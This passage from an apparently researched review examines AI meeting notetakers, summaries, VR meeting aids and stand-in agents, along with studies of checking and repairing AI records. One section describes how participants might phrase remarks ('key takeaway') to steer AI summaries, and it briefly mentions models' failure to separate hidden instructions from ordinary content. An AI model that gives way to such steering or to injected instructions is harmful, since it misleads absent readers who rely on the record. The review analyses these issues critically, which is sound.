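Other harms are so far only predictions. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warned that some tools fill gaps in poor audio with plausible text and delete the recording within 30 days. If a parent later told a court "I didn't say that", nobody could check. Lefley also expects some people to falsely claim that an accurate note is wrong because they know the audio is gone. Legal Futures reports no case in which either has happened.

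Both problems can occur without AI. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that some parents secretly record social workers because they don't trust the written notes. An AI tool could make disputes over the notes easier to settle if someone keeps the audio.

People affected by these records care a great deal about whether somebody checks them. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England for *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Each carer read about a care assessment with handwritten notes, AI notes that a social worker checked, or AI notes with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings dropped on almost every measure when the scenario didn't mention a check. When it did, carers rated the AI process higher than handwritten notes on transparency,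 but lower on privacy and on treating people as more than a case. Telling people that a social worker checked the summary could reassure them more than it should, because the check might have been a two-minute skim rather than a line-by-line review.

### Google's tool for questions to executives

AI summaries can also determine what a meeting discusses. Google employees used to submit questions for company-wide meetings through an internal tool called Dory and vote for the ones they wanted executives to answer. In April 2024 the company replaced Dory with Ask, which uses AI to combine similar questions into a summary. In *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) recounts what several anonymous employees told Business Insider. They could still read the original questions but could vote only on the AI versions, which they found softer and more comfortable for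 executives to answer. One accused the company of avoiding the specifics of individual questions.

A Google spokesperson denied that Ask softened questions and said it summarised them partly to avoid repetition. The spokesperson added that executives still faced direct questions on tough issues and that the tool was experimental. Fewer than 1% of employees had asked a question at these meetings in 2023, and twice as many were now asking and voting. If the doubling applies to that 1%, fewer than 2% were asking questions. Higher participation doesn't answer the complaint, because the tool could make questions blander even if more people asked and voted on them.

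Combining similar questions can push executives to address an awkward topic, but rewording them can let executives avoid the details. If three versions of a question about layoffs get 60, 50 and 40 votes, and a question about a new office gets 100, the office question comes first. If the tool combines the three and adds up their votes, the layoffs question comes first with 150. But if one of the three asked why a named division had cut staff after a record profit, and the combined version asks how the company approaches workforce planning, executives can address the topic without mentioning the division or the profit.

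The case shows that a company let an AI summary determine what people could vote on, so the summary directly controlled part of the agenda. The claim that the summaries were softer is unproven, because it rests on a few employees' impressions, and people who disliked the change were probably more likely to talk to a reporter. One employee thought the wording made no difference, because executives had been dodging questions for years.

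Google could settle much of this with the questions it already has. Independent raters could score how specific and critical each original question and each summary is, without knowing which is which. To test whether the tool changed the agenda, Google could let randomly chosen employees vote on the originals and compare the rankings. Raters could also judge whether executives gave more specific answers to the original questions.

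### Speaking for the notetaker

The employees at Google thought that software had weakened their questions, but participants could also try to use the software to their advantage. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this AI summarization optimization, comparing it to how website owners adjust their text to rank higher in search engines. They predict that people will use phrases such as "key takeaway", keep their statements short, repeat them, and speak early or when the topic changes. One of their examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

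Their argument holds only if people treat the AI summary as the authoritative record, the software favours certain ways of speaking, participants discover and use those ways of speaking, and being included in the summary affects what the group does.

The premise that AI summaries become the authoritative record of meetings is plausible, but how well it holds varies by workplace. Verma (2026), in *Google Meet exec on the knowledge engine hiding in your calendar*, argues that AI is turning conversations into organisational memory, as email did for written messages. Verma manages the product Google wants companies to use for this, so the claim is partly a sales pitch. The engineers in the automotive trial had no minutes for most of their meetings, so an AI summary could easily become the record by default. The Microsoft employees, by contrast, wanted to rewrite their summaries together.

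There is less support for the idea that particular phrases work. Evron and Schneier write that research confirms it, but the studies they describe mostly concern news articles, summarisation models in general, and models' failure to tell hidden instructions from ordinary content. That failure is a security problem, and exploiting it is quite different from saying "the key outcome is" in a meeting. Their advice on timing would also give mixed results. The models in the European Parliament audit did not all favour the same part of a debate, so always speaking first would help with some assistants but not others.

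Evron and Schneier cite no meeting in which anyone has done this, although parts of their essay describe it in the present tense. Learning what works would be harder than in web search, where site owners can watch their rankings change and adjust thousands of pages. A participant sees one summary per meeting, and a remark may be included or left out for many other reasons. Live notes could make learning easier, since people can see within minutes whether the assistant recorded their point and try again if it didn't.

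The advantage would also shrink as more people tried to gain it. Suppose a summary has room for a quarter of the remarks in a meeting, and calling a remark a "key takeaway" raises its chance of inclusion from 25% to 45%. If everybody did this, the average chance would return to 25%, because the summary would still have room for only a quarter of the remarks. Remarks by people who didn't know about the trick or didn't want to talk that way would be included less often.

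Including a remark in the summary may have no effect, at least on colleagues who heard the discussion. The donation experiment left real doubt about whether restating a proposal makes it more influential.

One objection is that people have always spoken for the minutes. A committee member who says "I'd like that minuted" is trying to influence the record, and politicians often give speeches in order to be quoted. Saying "the main decision is" also helps human listeners follow a discussion, so much of what Evron and Schneier describe is clear speaking. Their cost-overrun example might persuade colleagues directly, even without an AI taking notes.

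People wanted to influence meeting notes before AI, but the size of the effect may be different now. When someone asks a secretary to record a point, others can hear the request and object. A secretary may also notice that someone is repeating a weak point and leave it out. An AI assistant may not recognize that a participant says "key takeaway" in every meeting, and a phrase that influences the notes in one popular product could do so in thousands of companies.

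Both halves of the prediction can be tested. Researchers could take recordings of real meetings, have actors re-record some remarks with and without the signposting phrases, and count how often each version reaches the summary. To test whether people change how they speak, a company could introduce an assistant to randomly chosen teams and compare how often people in teams with and without it use such phrases before and after. An increase only in the teams with the assistant would suggest that people were adapting to it, although they might be trying to make the record accurate rather than unfair.

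### The person who sets the template or edits the notes

Anyone who controls the assistant's instructions can influence the notes much more easily than by choosing clever phrases. In the automotive trial, Baeuerle and colleagues instructed the model to leave out personal data, including names, and found none in the more than 20 summaries they checked by hand. This protected the engineers' privacy, which the engineers rated as very important. It also meant that a summary could report an objection but not who raised it, which would matter if the objector was the only safety specialist present.

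A template can have similar effects without mentioning any person. Suppose the supplier team's template has sections for "Decision", "Reasons" and "Next steps". Tom's worry about late deliveries fits none of them, so the assistant may drop it or turn it into a next step. An "Unresolved concerns" section would give his worry an obvious place. The template's designer may write it once, before anyone knows which decisions it will affect. Meers and colleagues note that tools in English social care summarise assessments into standardised templates, so one council's choice of headings could affect every family it assesses.

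Templates can also prevent bias. If every recap must include a section for objections, a manager can't quietly leave them out of one meeting's notes. An empty section might prompt someone to ask whether there really were no objections.

Editors act later and can respond to what was said. A host who changes "Priya opposed the plan" to "Priya raised questions about the plan" doesn't need to know how the model works. The edit might be a correction if Priya had only asked questions, but readers who missed the meeting couldn't tell. In the design by Baeuerle and colleagues, the person who called the meeting could revise the minutes to verify them and increase trust. That person often knows the subject best, but may also benefit most from a favourable account.

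Editing can also make the AI's part in a record harder to see. Morgan wants managers in Dumfries and Galloway to ensure that case records are personal to each family and don't look AI-generated. Bruff, speaking at the same CELCIS event, wanted decision-makers to be able to identify the use of AI more easily. A social worker could satisfy both by rewriting the note and labelling it as AI-assisted. Rewriting it without a label would remove the clumsy phrasing that might lead a judge to ask how the note was made.

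### Whether people hold back when a notetaker is on

Some people respond to recording by saying less. Corporate lawyer Justin Daniels refuses to discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off, according to *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, a July 2026 Associated Press report published by ABC News. He worries that sharing a conversation with an outside company could end attorney-client privilege. Others in the report worry about where companies store the data, how long they keep it, and whether software makes voiceprints without consent. Amy Dufrane, who heads a human resources training organisation, thinks companies shouldn't use AI notetakers at all.

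Lawyers have unusual reasons for caution, but some of the automotive engineers shared their concern. Four said that recording inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas, and four objected that it preserves statements people never meant to be permanent. Most of the engineers were still willing to be recorded if the company deleted the recording afterwards and used it for nothing else, with an average answer of 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). But willingness to be recorded is a poor guide to candour, because someone can agree to a recording and then keep a half-formed idea to themselves.

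In social work, the people with the most at stake may have the least say over the recording. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a recording device made children uncomfortable, particularly those with bad experiences of recorded police interviews. Others would not use one with a person who had paranoia or schizophrenia. The same study also found that some social workers communicated better because they were not taking notes, so a recorder's effect on how openly people talk could differ between conversations.

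This evidence is all stated worries and professional observations. It can't establish how much people hold back, because nobody compared what people said with the notetaker on and off. Researchers could measure this by giving groups a hidden profile task, telling a randomly chosen subset of the groups that an AI would record and summarise the discussion for their employer, and counting how many facts went unmentioned.

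Even mild reticence could harm a decision, because it has more effect on facts that only one person knows than on facts that everyone knows. In the supplier example, each person had a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they knew. Suppose recording reduces this to 40%.

| | Not recorded | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fact all three know comes up | 87.5% | 78.4% |
| Chance that a fact only one person knows comes up | 50% | 40% |
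| Supplier A's advantages mentioned, on average | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| Supplier B's advantages mentioned, on average | 1.50 | 1.20 |

The shared facts become about a tenth less likely to come up and the unshared ones a fifth less likely, so A's lead grows from 0.25 to 0.37 advantages. Even a complete and accurate recap would not include the facts people decided not to mention.

People can also turn the notetaker off for the sensitive part of a meeting, as ABC News suggests. The record then omits what the group said during that part. If the supplier team discusses a rumour with the notetaker off that supplier A is close to bankruptcy, and chooses B because of it, the recap may attribute the choice to B's longer warranty. A manager who later finds a cheaper supplier with the same warranty might reverse the decision without learning about the rumour.

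## Studies of immersive meetings and of agents that attend in a person's place

Ordinary meeting software mostly records what people say and type. In an immersive meeting, which takes place in virtual reality or with virtual content overlaid on a real room, headsets can also record where people sit, point and look. These signals could give AI more ways to influence a discussion. Researchers have measured effects on attention, memory and speaking time, but none of the studies below compared the decisions groups made with and without the AI. Studies of stand-in agents, which attend or speak in place of an absent person, have the same gap, even though a group may ask an agent to agree to something on that person's behalf.

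### What a headset adds

If the supplier team met in headsets, software could use the extra information in several ways.

| What the headset adds | How it could influence the team | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An AI figure at the table reminds the team of an absent colleague | Whether the colleague seemed present |
| Gesture | An AI figure points at supplier B's parts, which makes B more memorable | Participants' comments, with no comparison group |
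| Head or eye direction | Software sees that nobody is looking at Tom and prompts Serena to ask his view | Speaking time |
| Placement of AI text | A summary above Serena's head draws attention to her argument | Time spent looking at speakers, and recall |

### Catching up after an interruption

Someone who takes a phone call during a meeting has to catch up while the others keep talking. In *Since U Been Gone*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three displays that could help people do this in virtual reality, including their own, EngageSync.

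| Display | Where the text appears | What a returning person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Table panel | On the table in front of the reader | The transcript from where they left off, or summaries of each remark |
| Captions | Above each speaker, all the time | Current speech, or each person's previous remark |
| EngageSync | Above each speaker, when needed | A 15-word AI summary of what each person said during the absence |

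Thirty people from a university listened to recorded debates, half of them with three speakers and half with seven. Everyone tried all three displays, each with a different topic. Three minutes into each debate, a phone rang, and the software moved the listener to another virtual room to do arithmetic for four minutes.

Listeners looked at the speakers more with EngageSync than with the table panel. When they watched a replay and marked when they felt they had caught up, they chose an earlier moment with EngageSync than with captions. On a quiz about what had happened, listeners in the seven-speaker meetings scored significantly higher with EngageSync than with captions, but not significantly higher than with the table panel. With three speakers, or across all 30 people, scores did not differ significantly between the displays.

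In the seven-speaker debates, 6 of 15 listeners with the table panel and 3 of 15 with captions couldn't recall the main point of the person who spoke least. Everyone with EngageSync could. This would matter in a hidden profile, where a quiet member may hold the decisive fact. However, the p-value was 0.046 and the groups were small, so a few different answers could have removed the effect.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the text's position from that of its content, because the displays differed in both. EngageSync's summaries were the same length for everyone, however much they had said, which could remove most of the detail from an expert's objection. The debates used the same script for both group sizes, so if each speaker had one summary, listeners could read up to 105 words about the missed four minutes with seven speakers, but only 45 with three. This could partly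 explain why recall improved only in the larger group.

In an earlier trial with live discussion, Lee and colleagues checked the AI's summaries of individual remarks and found significant errors in 2% of them. At that rate, someone who returned to seven summaries would have a 13% chance of seeing at least one significant error, if errors are independent.

The 12 participants in that trial met in groups of three with a researcher and had to agree on two items out of seven. Each participant left for four minutes and then rejoined. They spent about 56% of the measured time looking at the table panel when it showed a full transcript, and 30% when it showed summaries. The researchers measured gaze, workload and social presence but did not compare the groups' choices.

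### Prompts that only one person can see

A headset can also show AI text to one member of a group without the others seeing it. Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChatMuse* with 18 people, who talked in person in six groups. One member of each group wore a headset that overlaid text on their view of the room.

A camera tracked the other members' heads, and software estimated from this who was looking at whom. A language model used these estimates, the transcript and an estimate of each speaker's emotion to determine whether to show help. The help was at most 50 words and could include something for the wearer to say. If it mentioned someone, it appeared above that person's head. Otherwise it appeared above whoever the wearer was looking at, or straight ahead if they weren't looking at anyone.

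Each group had three discussions of about 15 minutes. In one, the wearer got no prompts. In another, the wearer got prompts, and in the remaining one the software also used the wearer's gaze to judge which prompts had been useful. It scored each prompt as

u = t / T

where t is how long the wearer looked at the text and T is how long an average adult would take to read it, at 238 words a minute. For a 50-word prompt, T is 12.6 seconds, so a wearer who looked at it for 6.3 seconds would give it a score of 0.5. The measure is crude, because people may also look at a prompt for a long time when it confuses them.

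The averages below come from the published figures for the six groups. Inequality is the standard deviation of members' shares of speaking time, in percentage points. Similarity measures how closely the wearer's words matched the wording the AI had suggested.

| | No prompts | Prompts | Prompts adjusted using gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in speaking time | 17.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| Similarity to suggested wording | Not measured | 0.38 | 0.47 |

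In a group of three, an inequality of 17.5 could mean that members spoke for 51%, 33% and 16% of the time, while 6.1 could mean 39%, 33% and 27%. Inequality was lowest with the adjusted prompts in all six groups, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But it's surprising that the adjustment had such a large effect when ordinary prompts had none, especially since most wearers noticed no difference between the two versions. The result needs to be replicated with more groups.

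More equal speaking time also doesn't mean more equal influence, particularly if one person's words come partly from an AI. The similarity scores don't show how much the wearers borrowed, because the AI based its suggestions on the conversation and may have proposed things they were about to say anyway. Zhou and colleagues could have estimated this by also generating suggestions during the discussion without prompts, hiding them from the wearer, and measuring the similarity there.

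Most of the other members could barely tell when the wearer was getting help, although some described the wearer as a "presenter" or as artificial when changing topics. In one group, members were discussing places like Cuba when the wearer abruptly remarked that the Bahamas was sunny and nice. A colleague suspected that the AI had prompted this to bring the conversation back on topic. An AI could steer a group this way without the others knowing where the idea came from, whereas everyone in a text discussion can see an AI facilitator's messages. The researchers did not measure which destinations groups favoured, so the remark may not have affected the group's choice.

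In *Augmenting Teamwork through AI Agents as Spatial Collaborators*, Fernández-Espinosa and Gómez-Zará (2025) propose agents that respond to a whole team instead of one wearer. Such an agent might create a virtual blackboard when the team starts to brainstorm, or restore an earlier arrangement of objects to help people remember a discussion. An agent that chose what to put on the board could also set the order of the options. This position paper has no participants, task or comparison, so it offers no evidence on whether such agents would help or harm decisions.

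### Immersive platforms in late 2026

Few of these effects will matter if hardly anyone meets in a headset. In 2025, Lee and colleagues listed Mozilla Hubs, Spatial and Meta Horizon Workrooms as popular platforms. Mozilla had ended its support for Hubs in May 2024, and Meta discontinued Workrooms as a standalone app in February 2026. Zhou and colleagues still cited Spatial as a commercial shared workspace in 2026. None of the studies gives usage figures, but the loss of two of these products suggests that demand for headset meetings has been weak.

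In *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*, Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues (2025) used their own virtual-reality prototype for eleven meetings over two months in 2024, but went back to Zoom when they had to share digital content or lacked a headset. Their main idea, an agent that attends in place of an absent colleague, doesn't require a headset and could spread through ordinary video calls.

### Briefing a stand-in and hearing back from it

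In Bai and colleagues' design, someone who can't attend a meeting reads the agenda and prepares an answer to each item. An animated figure takes that person's place in the virtual room, turns toward whoever is speaking, and gives the prepared answer when somebody asks about an item. The absent person later watches a recording from the figure's position, corrects its answers, and records replies for the others to watch.

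The researchers tried part of this with 15 pairs of people who knew each other. Each pair planned a weekend with a fictional friend called Lee, whose stand-in had recorded answers about the place, the activity and the food. A researcher listened and played the answers by hand, so the study tested how people react to a stand-in but didn't test how well an AI can run one.

Fourteen of the 15 pairs took Lee's preferences into account. This is limited evidence of the stand-in's influence, because the researchers had told the pairs to consider all three people's preferences, and no pairs planned the weekend without a stand-in. A written note from Lee might have worked just as well. However, one participant reported switching from pizza to beef noodles after the stand-in pointed at a model of the noodles, which suggests that gestures can affect choices.

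The stand-in made Lee seem partly present. 73% of participants said they felt there were three people in the meeting, but participants rated Lee's social presence about 0.75 standard deviations below that of their live partner. When they watched the recording from Lee's position, 87% wanted to treat the stand-in differently in future. Many had thought they were including Lee but saw that they had often ignored the stand-in.

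An agent that attends in someone's place may have more influence if it resembles that person. In *Dittos*, Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 39 people in ten teams at a large technology company meet with two agents that researchers controlled behind the scenes. One, the Ditto, looked and sounded like an absent colleague, and the other did not. The Ditto showed more promise in evoking presence and trust and in informing decisions. These findings mainly concern how people experienced the meetings, and don't establish that the teams made different or better decisions. If a familiar face makes people trust an agent more, they may also question its mistakes less, which would be a form of automation bias.

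Ford and Inkpen (2026) argue that a Ditto must report back, because relationships can develop only if the absent person learns what happened. This report is a recap for someone who wasn't at the meeting. If the agent misunderstood a question, it may also misreport the question, and the absent person would then have no reason to suspect a problem.

### How well language models take part

Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting Delegate*, tested whether language models could speak in meetings on a person's behalf. They cut off each of 61 transcripts of real project meetings just before a participant spoke. A model received that person's goals and information and had to decide whether to speak and what to say. The researchers compared its response with what the person had said.

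The benchmark has 846 such cases. In another 294, the conversation didn't concern the person the model represented, so the model should have stayed silent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded in 70% to 80% of the cases that called for a response, and stayed silent in a similar share of the cases that called for silence. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more cautious, with a silence rate of about 90%. Across the models, the response included at least one of the main points the person had made in about 60% of cases.

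GPT-4o responded to 94% of direct cues, but only 68% when the transcript replaced the person's name with a similar-sounding word. A human colleague would usually recognise such an error, for example "Jason" in place of "Jisen".

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what a stand-in could do today. A more lasting limitation is that Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract each person's briefing from what that person said in the meeting. The briefing therefore usually contained the information needed for the answer, whereas real absentees have to guess beforehand what others will ask.

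### Questions outside the brief

Suppose Priya can't attend the supplier meeting and tells the agent standing in for her that she prefers supplier B. Tom then reports that B has raised its price by 10%, and Serena asks the agent whether Priya still agrees. The agent's answer depends on how much authority it has. Hu and colleagues describe three levels of authority.

| Level | What the agent may share | What it may decide |
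|---|---|---|
| Execute | Only what the person has approved | Nothing |
| Assist | Some conclusions from sensitive information, within privacy limits | It proposes a decision and asks the person to approve it |
| Delegate | Whatever fits the person's goals and preferences | It decides by itself |

Their prototype works at the "execute" level, as did Lee's stand-in, which promised a later reply when asked about anything outside its three topics. Some participants wanted this caution in their own stand-ins, and one said that the agent should ask first for important decisions. Others found the stand-in's limited answers frustrating and wanted it to be smarter and more proactive. Bai and colleagues later built a version that uses a language model and can join in when a relevant topic comes up, but they did not test it in their experiments.

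Deferring also delays decisions. Suppose Serena and Tom disagree on 40% of yes-or-no decisions, so Priya's vote settles those. If the stand-in guesses her vote correctly 80% of the time, the team will reach a different result than it would have with Priya there on 8% of all decisions (0.4 × 0.2). If the stand-in always defers, the team avoids those errors but has to wait for Priya on 40% of decisions. Guessing may be reasonable for choosing a lunch venue, but probably not for signing a contract.

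### Whether an answer counts as consent

Even a correct answer about Priya's preferences isn't her consent. She may prefer B but want to see the contract before agreeing. A group in a hurry could easily miss this distinction, and an assistant that processes the sentence "Priya prefers B" might label the decision "Aligned", recording her as supporting a price she has never seen.

Bai and colleagues report that participants treated the stand-in's answers as genuine input from Lee, although one wanted to check with him afterwards. The researchers did not ask whether participants thought the answers committed Lee to the plan, and leave open whether people should attribute a stand-in's errors to the absent person or to the system. Leong and colleagues also identified accountability as a concern. Researchers could test what groups infer by changing a proposal after the absent person has briefed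 the agent, then seeing whether the group asks for new approval or records the person as agreeing.

Gestures could make the confusion worse. In Bai and colleagues' study, the stand-in nodded while people spoke, as a sign of listening. People often take a nod for agreement, and the stand-in would have nodded in the same way at a proposal that Lee hated. The study did not test whether participants took the nods for agreement.

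The absent person can object later, but by then the group may have moved on. Bai and colleagues had 15 other people play the absent friend and watch recordings of the meetings. Most left comments, and many felt included when people in the recording asked for their opinion. But one recorded a comment about being bad at swimming and then saw the others choose a beach anyway. The full design would send such comments back to the group for another round, which protects the absent person only if the group keeps the decision open until the comments arrive.

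## Trials of ways to check and correct the AI record

A correction helps only if it arrives while the group can still use it. Researchers have tried to catch problems sooner by having software repair the summary, having participants build the record as they talk, and prompting people to run their meetings differently. The repaired summaries scored better and participants liked building the record, but prompts about goals and inclusion have rarely produced a measurable change in how meetings go. None of these trials measured whether groups made better decisions. Some simpler checks, such as reading decisions aloud before everyone leaves, would take very little effort, but the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments in other settings.

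### Having language models find and repair errors

Kirstein and colleagues used their 200 annotated summaries to test whether a language model could find and correct the errors in them. In the first phase, a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo checked for each of the nine types of error. Each copy received a definition of the error, two examples and, for errors such as omissions, the meeting transcript. It explained its reasoning and answered yes or no to whether the summary contained that error. In the second phase, another copy used these explanations to rewrite the summary.

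The researchers scored the first phase by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that the model flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing would score 50%. The nine copies averaged about 86%. They did best on repetition (96%) and total omissions (90%), and worst on partial omissions (76%) and hallucinations (72%). Dividing up the work helped, since a single copy that looked for all nine types of error at once scored only 59% on hallucinations.

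A checker that scores 72% can still give mostly false warnings when few recaps are faulty. Suppose one recap in ten misrepresents the meeting, and the checker correctly judges 72% of both faulty and accurate recaps. In 100 recaps, it would flag about 7 of the 10 faulty ones and 25 of the 90 accurate ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. In a smaller test on faulty summaries, GPT-4 reported a hallucination in every one, although only 57.5% contained one. A warning on every recap would be no more useful than the "Verify" prompt beside every instruction in the flight simulator. Newer models can probably do better, but buyers still need to know how often a checker raises false alarms.

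The table shows how an AI judge rated the summaries after the second phase. A lower rank is better, and the other scores run from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Average rank | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with errors | 6.75 | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4 writes a new summary | 4.84 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4 revises the original in one step | 4.82 | 3.09 | 3.44 |
| Two-phase method | 3.75 | 3.14 | 3.20 |
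| Written by a human | 4.04 | 3.05 | 3.21 |

The two-phase method greatly improved the original summaries, but so did asking GPT-4 to revise them with the transcript. The advantage of the extra phase appears mainly in the ranking, where GPT-4 was also the judge and assessed the same types of error as the checkers. This overlap may have biased the ranking towards the repaired summaries, which could explain why they ranked above the human ones. However, when the researchers checked the judge's rankings, they agreed with human annotators 92% of the time.

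Repair can also add errors. In the version that ranked best, the rewriting model had no access to the transcript, so it could not reject false reports of errors. When the researchers gave it suggested corrections as well as explanations, the two sometimes contradicted each other and wrong information got into the summary. They also repeated the whole process up to ten times. Some rounds improved the summaries further, but others made them much worse by adding repetition and hallucinations.

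A checker that relies on the transcript can't detect a misheard word that makes sense in context, or a promise attributed to the wrong person. Participants can, and *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that lets them fix speaker labels during the meeting. Speech recognisers sometimes join two people's turns, so correcting the name on one remark could put the wrong name on the other. The developers reduced this risk by telling the model to change only the words the user referred to. But they tested the system with simulated corrections, so the results don't show how often busy participants would notice a wrong name.

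### Building the record during the discussion

In *MeetMap*, Chen, Yap and colleagues (2025) gave people a larger part in making the record. They recruited ten pairs of strangers at the University of Michigan and asked each pair to agree on campus issues, such as whether lecturers should check attendance. The members of each pair started with different views. Each pair tried three systems, discussing a different issue with each.

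The standard system was a Zoom call with a shared Google document and Otter.ai, which showed a live transcript and added to its summary about every three minutes. In both versions of MeetMap, GPT-4 turned each person's remarks into short notes within moments and labelled them as questions, ideas, pros or cons. With Human-Map, the notes appeared in a side panel, and the pair dragged the ones they wanted onto a shared canvas and linked them. With AI-Map, the software arranged and linked the notes whenever the topic changed, and the pair could edit the result.

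Participants rated both versions higher than the standard system for keeping up with the discussion and reaching consensus. (The paper gives one of the p-values for keeping up as 0.46, presumably a misprint for 0.046.) They seemed to benefit more from Human-Map than from AI-Map. Fourteen of the 20 said building the map helped them understand the session and recall it more easily, while five found it harder to recall the discussion with AI-Map.

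Neither version significantly increased reported workload compared with the standard system, although six people said Human-Map took more mental effort than AI-Map. Thirteen felt more in control with Human-Map. With AI-Map, some held back from editing because they didn't know which notes the software was about to move.

The two versions also seemed to affect how people treated mistakes. Six participants said they were more critical of the AI's notes in Human-Map because they felt responsible for the finished map. With AI-Map, only two pointed out inaccurate notes, and one said a few errors didn't matter because the map had taken so little work. But people using AI-Map opened the transcript behind a note more often, so they weren't simply accepting every note. Chen and colleagues did not check the notes' accuracy, so we don't know which version left more errors in the record.

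People may also find it easier to point out a mistake by the AI than one by a colleague. Several participants felt more comfortable changing the AI's notes than their partner's. One noticed that something they had thought was a benefit was listed as a "con", and used this to ask whether the pair had misunderstood each other.

This is encouraging, but the evidence for better understanding is self-reported. The researchers did not test what participants remembered or judge their decisions. MeetMap's notes also appeared much faster than Otter's summaries, so people may have liked the speed more than the map. A larger group could find a shared canvas hard to manage, since seven of the ten pairs edited it without discussing their changes, which sometimes surprised the other person.

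### Prompts about a meeting's goals

An assistant is more likely to mistake a suggestion for a decision if the participants don't know whether they are supposed to decide anything. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Scott and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 real meetings at a technology company and found that only four had clearly stated goals. The researchers then showed 15 employees recordings of their own meetings with two kinds of AI help added. One was a display that linked each topic to goals the AI had inferred. The other was a question that popped up if the group had set no clear goal within five minutes or seemed to have drifted off topic. Participants could then vote on whether to stop and discuss it.

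The question made people think about what the meeting was for, but four found it intrusive and five felt such interruptions would pressure them to respond. It sometimes appeared after the group had settled the matter. Some junior staff worried that it would single them out for straying off topic. The display was less disruptive, but six people said it was easy to ignore and five said it could overload them.

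Six people also accepted the goals in the display at first and found discrepancies only when they looked again. If people can misjudge an AI's account of their own meeting's purpose, a quick look at a recap may be a weak check. Because participants watched a recording, the study captured what they thought they would do, not what they did in a live meeting.

Asking people about their goals beforehand avoids interrupting the meeting. In *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), 18 employees discussed upcoming meetings with an AI assistant and later reported benefits, but people who have just prepared for a meeting may expect it to go better. *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2026) was a stronger test because it was a large, preregistered field experiment. Brief prompts to think about goals before meetings did not produce a statistically significant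 improvement in meeting effectiveness.

### Agents that ask people to include others

A recap can't include an objection that someone never got the chance to make. The principles-based facilitator in the donation experiment addressed this in front of the whole group. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried private messages instead. Their agent tracked speaking time in a video call and asked the quieter members whether they had felt able to contribute. If someone reported a problem, the agent sent the host or the most talkative member a chart and some advice.

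The trial involved 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which had the agent. Each group ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving at sea. Groups with the agent rated their meetings better on communication and status effects (whether some people dominated or intimidated others), two of the four measures. Yet the researchers concluded that the agent had not improved anyone's behaviour. Two of the three most talkative people who got its messages and later gave interviews had missed all the messages. Hosts tended to think they were already including everyone. One host, who looked at the chart but skipped the advice, had done 69% of the talking and still felt they had consulted the others.

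The better ratings may have been a placebo effect, since they were much the same when the researchers looked only at groups that had received no advice. In the first five groups with the agent, it sent advice only twice, once because a participant had typed the wrong answer. The researchers therefore triggered the advice themselves in the last two groups. Of the 17 people who received questions, 4 found the agent distracting and 10 did not.

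*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that put more pressure on people to change. After a meeting, an agent called Emily privately collected feedback for colleagues. Before the next meeting, it passed the feedback on without naming the sender, asked each recipient to set a goal, and had them recall a time they had failed to meet it. The idea is that people who notice a gap between their values and behaviour will try to close it.

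The lab study had 28 participants in seven groups whose members already knew each other. They rated the meeting after Emily's conversation higher than the meeting without it on four of five measures of quality, and many said the conversation had changed how they took part. According to the abstract, the agent made speaking times more balanced, but neither test of this was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15). With only seven groups, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Every group also had the meeting without the conversation first, so people may have rated the second meeting higher because they had warmed up.

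The field study followed ten people at a consulting firm for three weeks and found no significant improvement on any measure. Only four of them gave feedback through Emily, compared with 20 of the 28 people in the lab, and only one of the four offered substantial criticism. The consultants were busy and tended to rush through the conversation, and some thought its questions didn't suit a quick daily check-in. Senior staff worried that junior colleagues would never learn to give criticism in person. A few people found it valuable to stop and think. One realised they had been expecting too much of a less experienced colleague and decided to go back to the basics.

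Houtti and colleagues used the survival ranking again in the lab, along with a murder mystery. Both tasks have accepted answers, so scoring the groups' solutions would have shown whether more inclusive meetings led to better decisions.

### Five simple checks on one wrong line

Suppose Serena, Tom and Priya are discussing software vendors. Priya says, "Let's consider vendor X." Serena wants a second quote first, and Tom offers to contact vendor X by Friday. The recap reads: "The team chose vendor X. Tom will request a contract by Friday." Their manager, who missed the meeting, could easily approve the purchase.

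Before the call ends, Tom could read out "The team chose vendor X" and ask whether that is right. Everyone's memory would still be fresh, and Serena would have an obvious reason to object. None of the trials described here tested this procedure. The flight simulator study offers some indirect support, because training helped crews reject wrong instructions, and a sentence read aloud also gives people something specific to reject. But each person may wait for someone else to speak, so asking each of them in turn would be safer.

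Reading out two or three decisions from the AI notes works only if the notes are ready before people leave. Baeuerle and colleagues point out that the organizer can finish checking AI minutes only after the meeting ends. The read-out is less thorough than that check, but the people who can correct mistakes are still there.

AI meeting summaries can link each claim to the transcript, so that a manager who reads "chose vendor X" could click on it and find Priya saying "Let's consider vendor X". The best evidence for such links comes from medical records. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), people answered questions about doctors' notes that came with AI summaries. When the summary contained a hallucination, they answered 12.5% of questions correctly without links and 70% with them. When experts had verified the summary, the figures were 75% and 90%, a difference that was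 not statistically significant.

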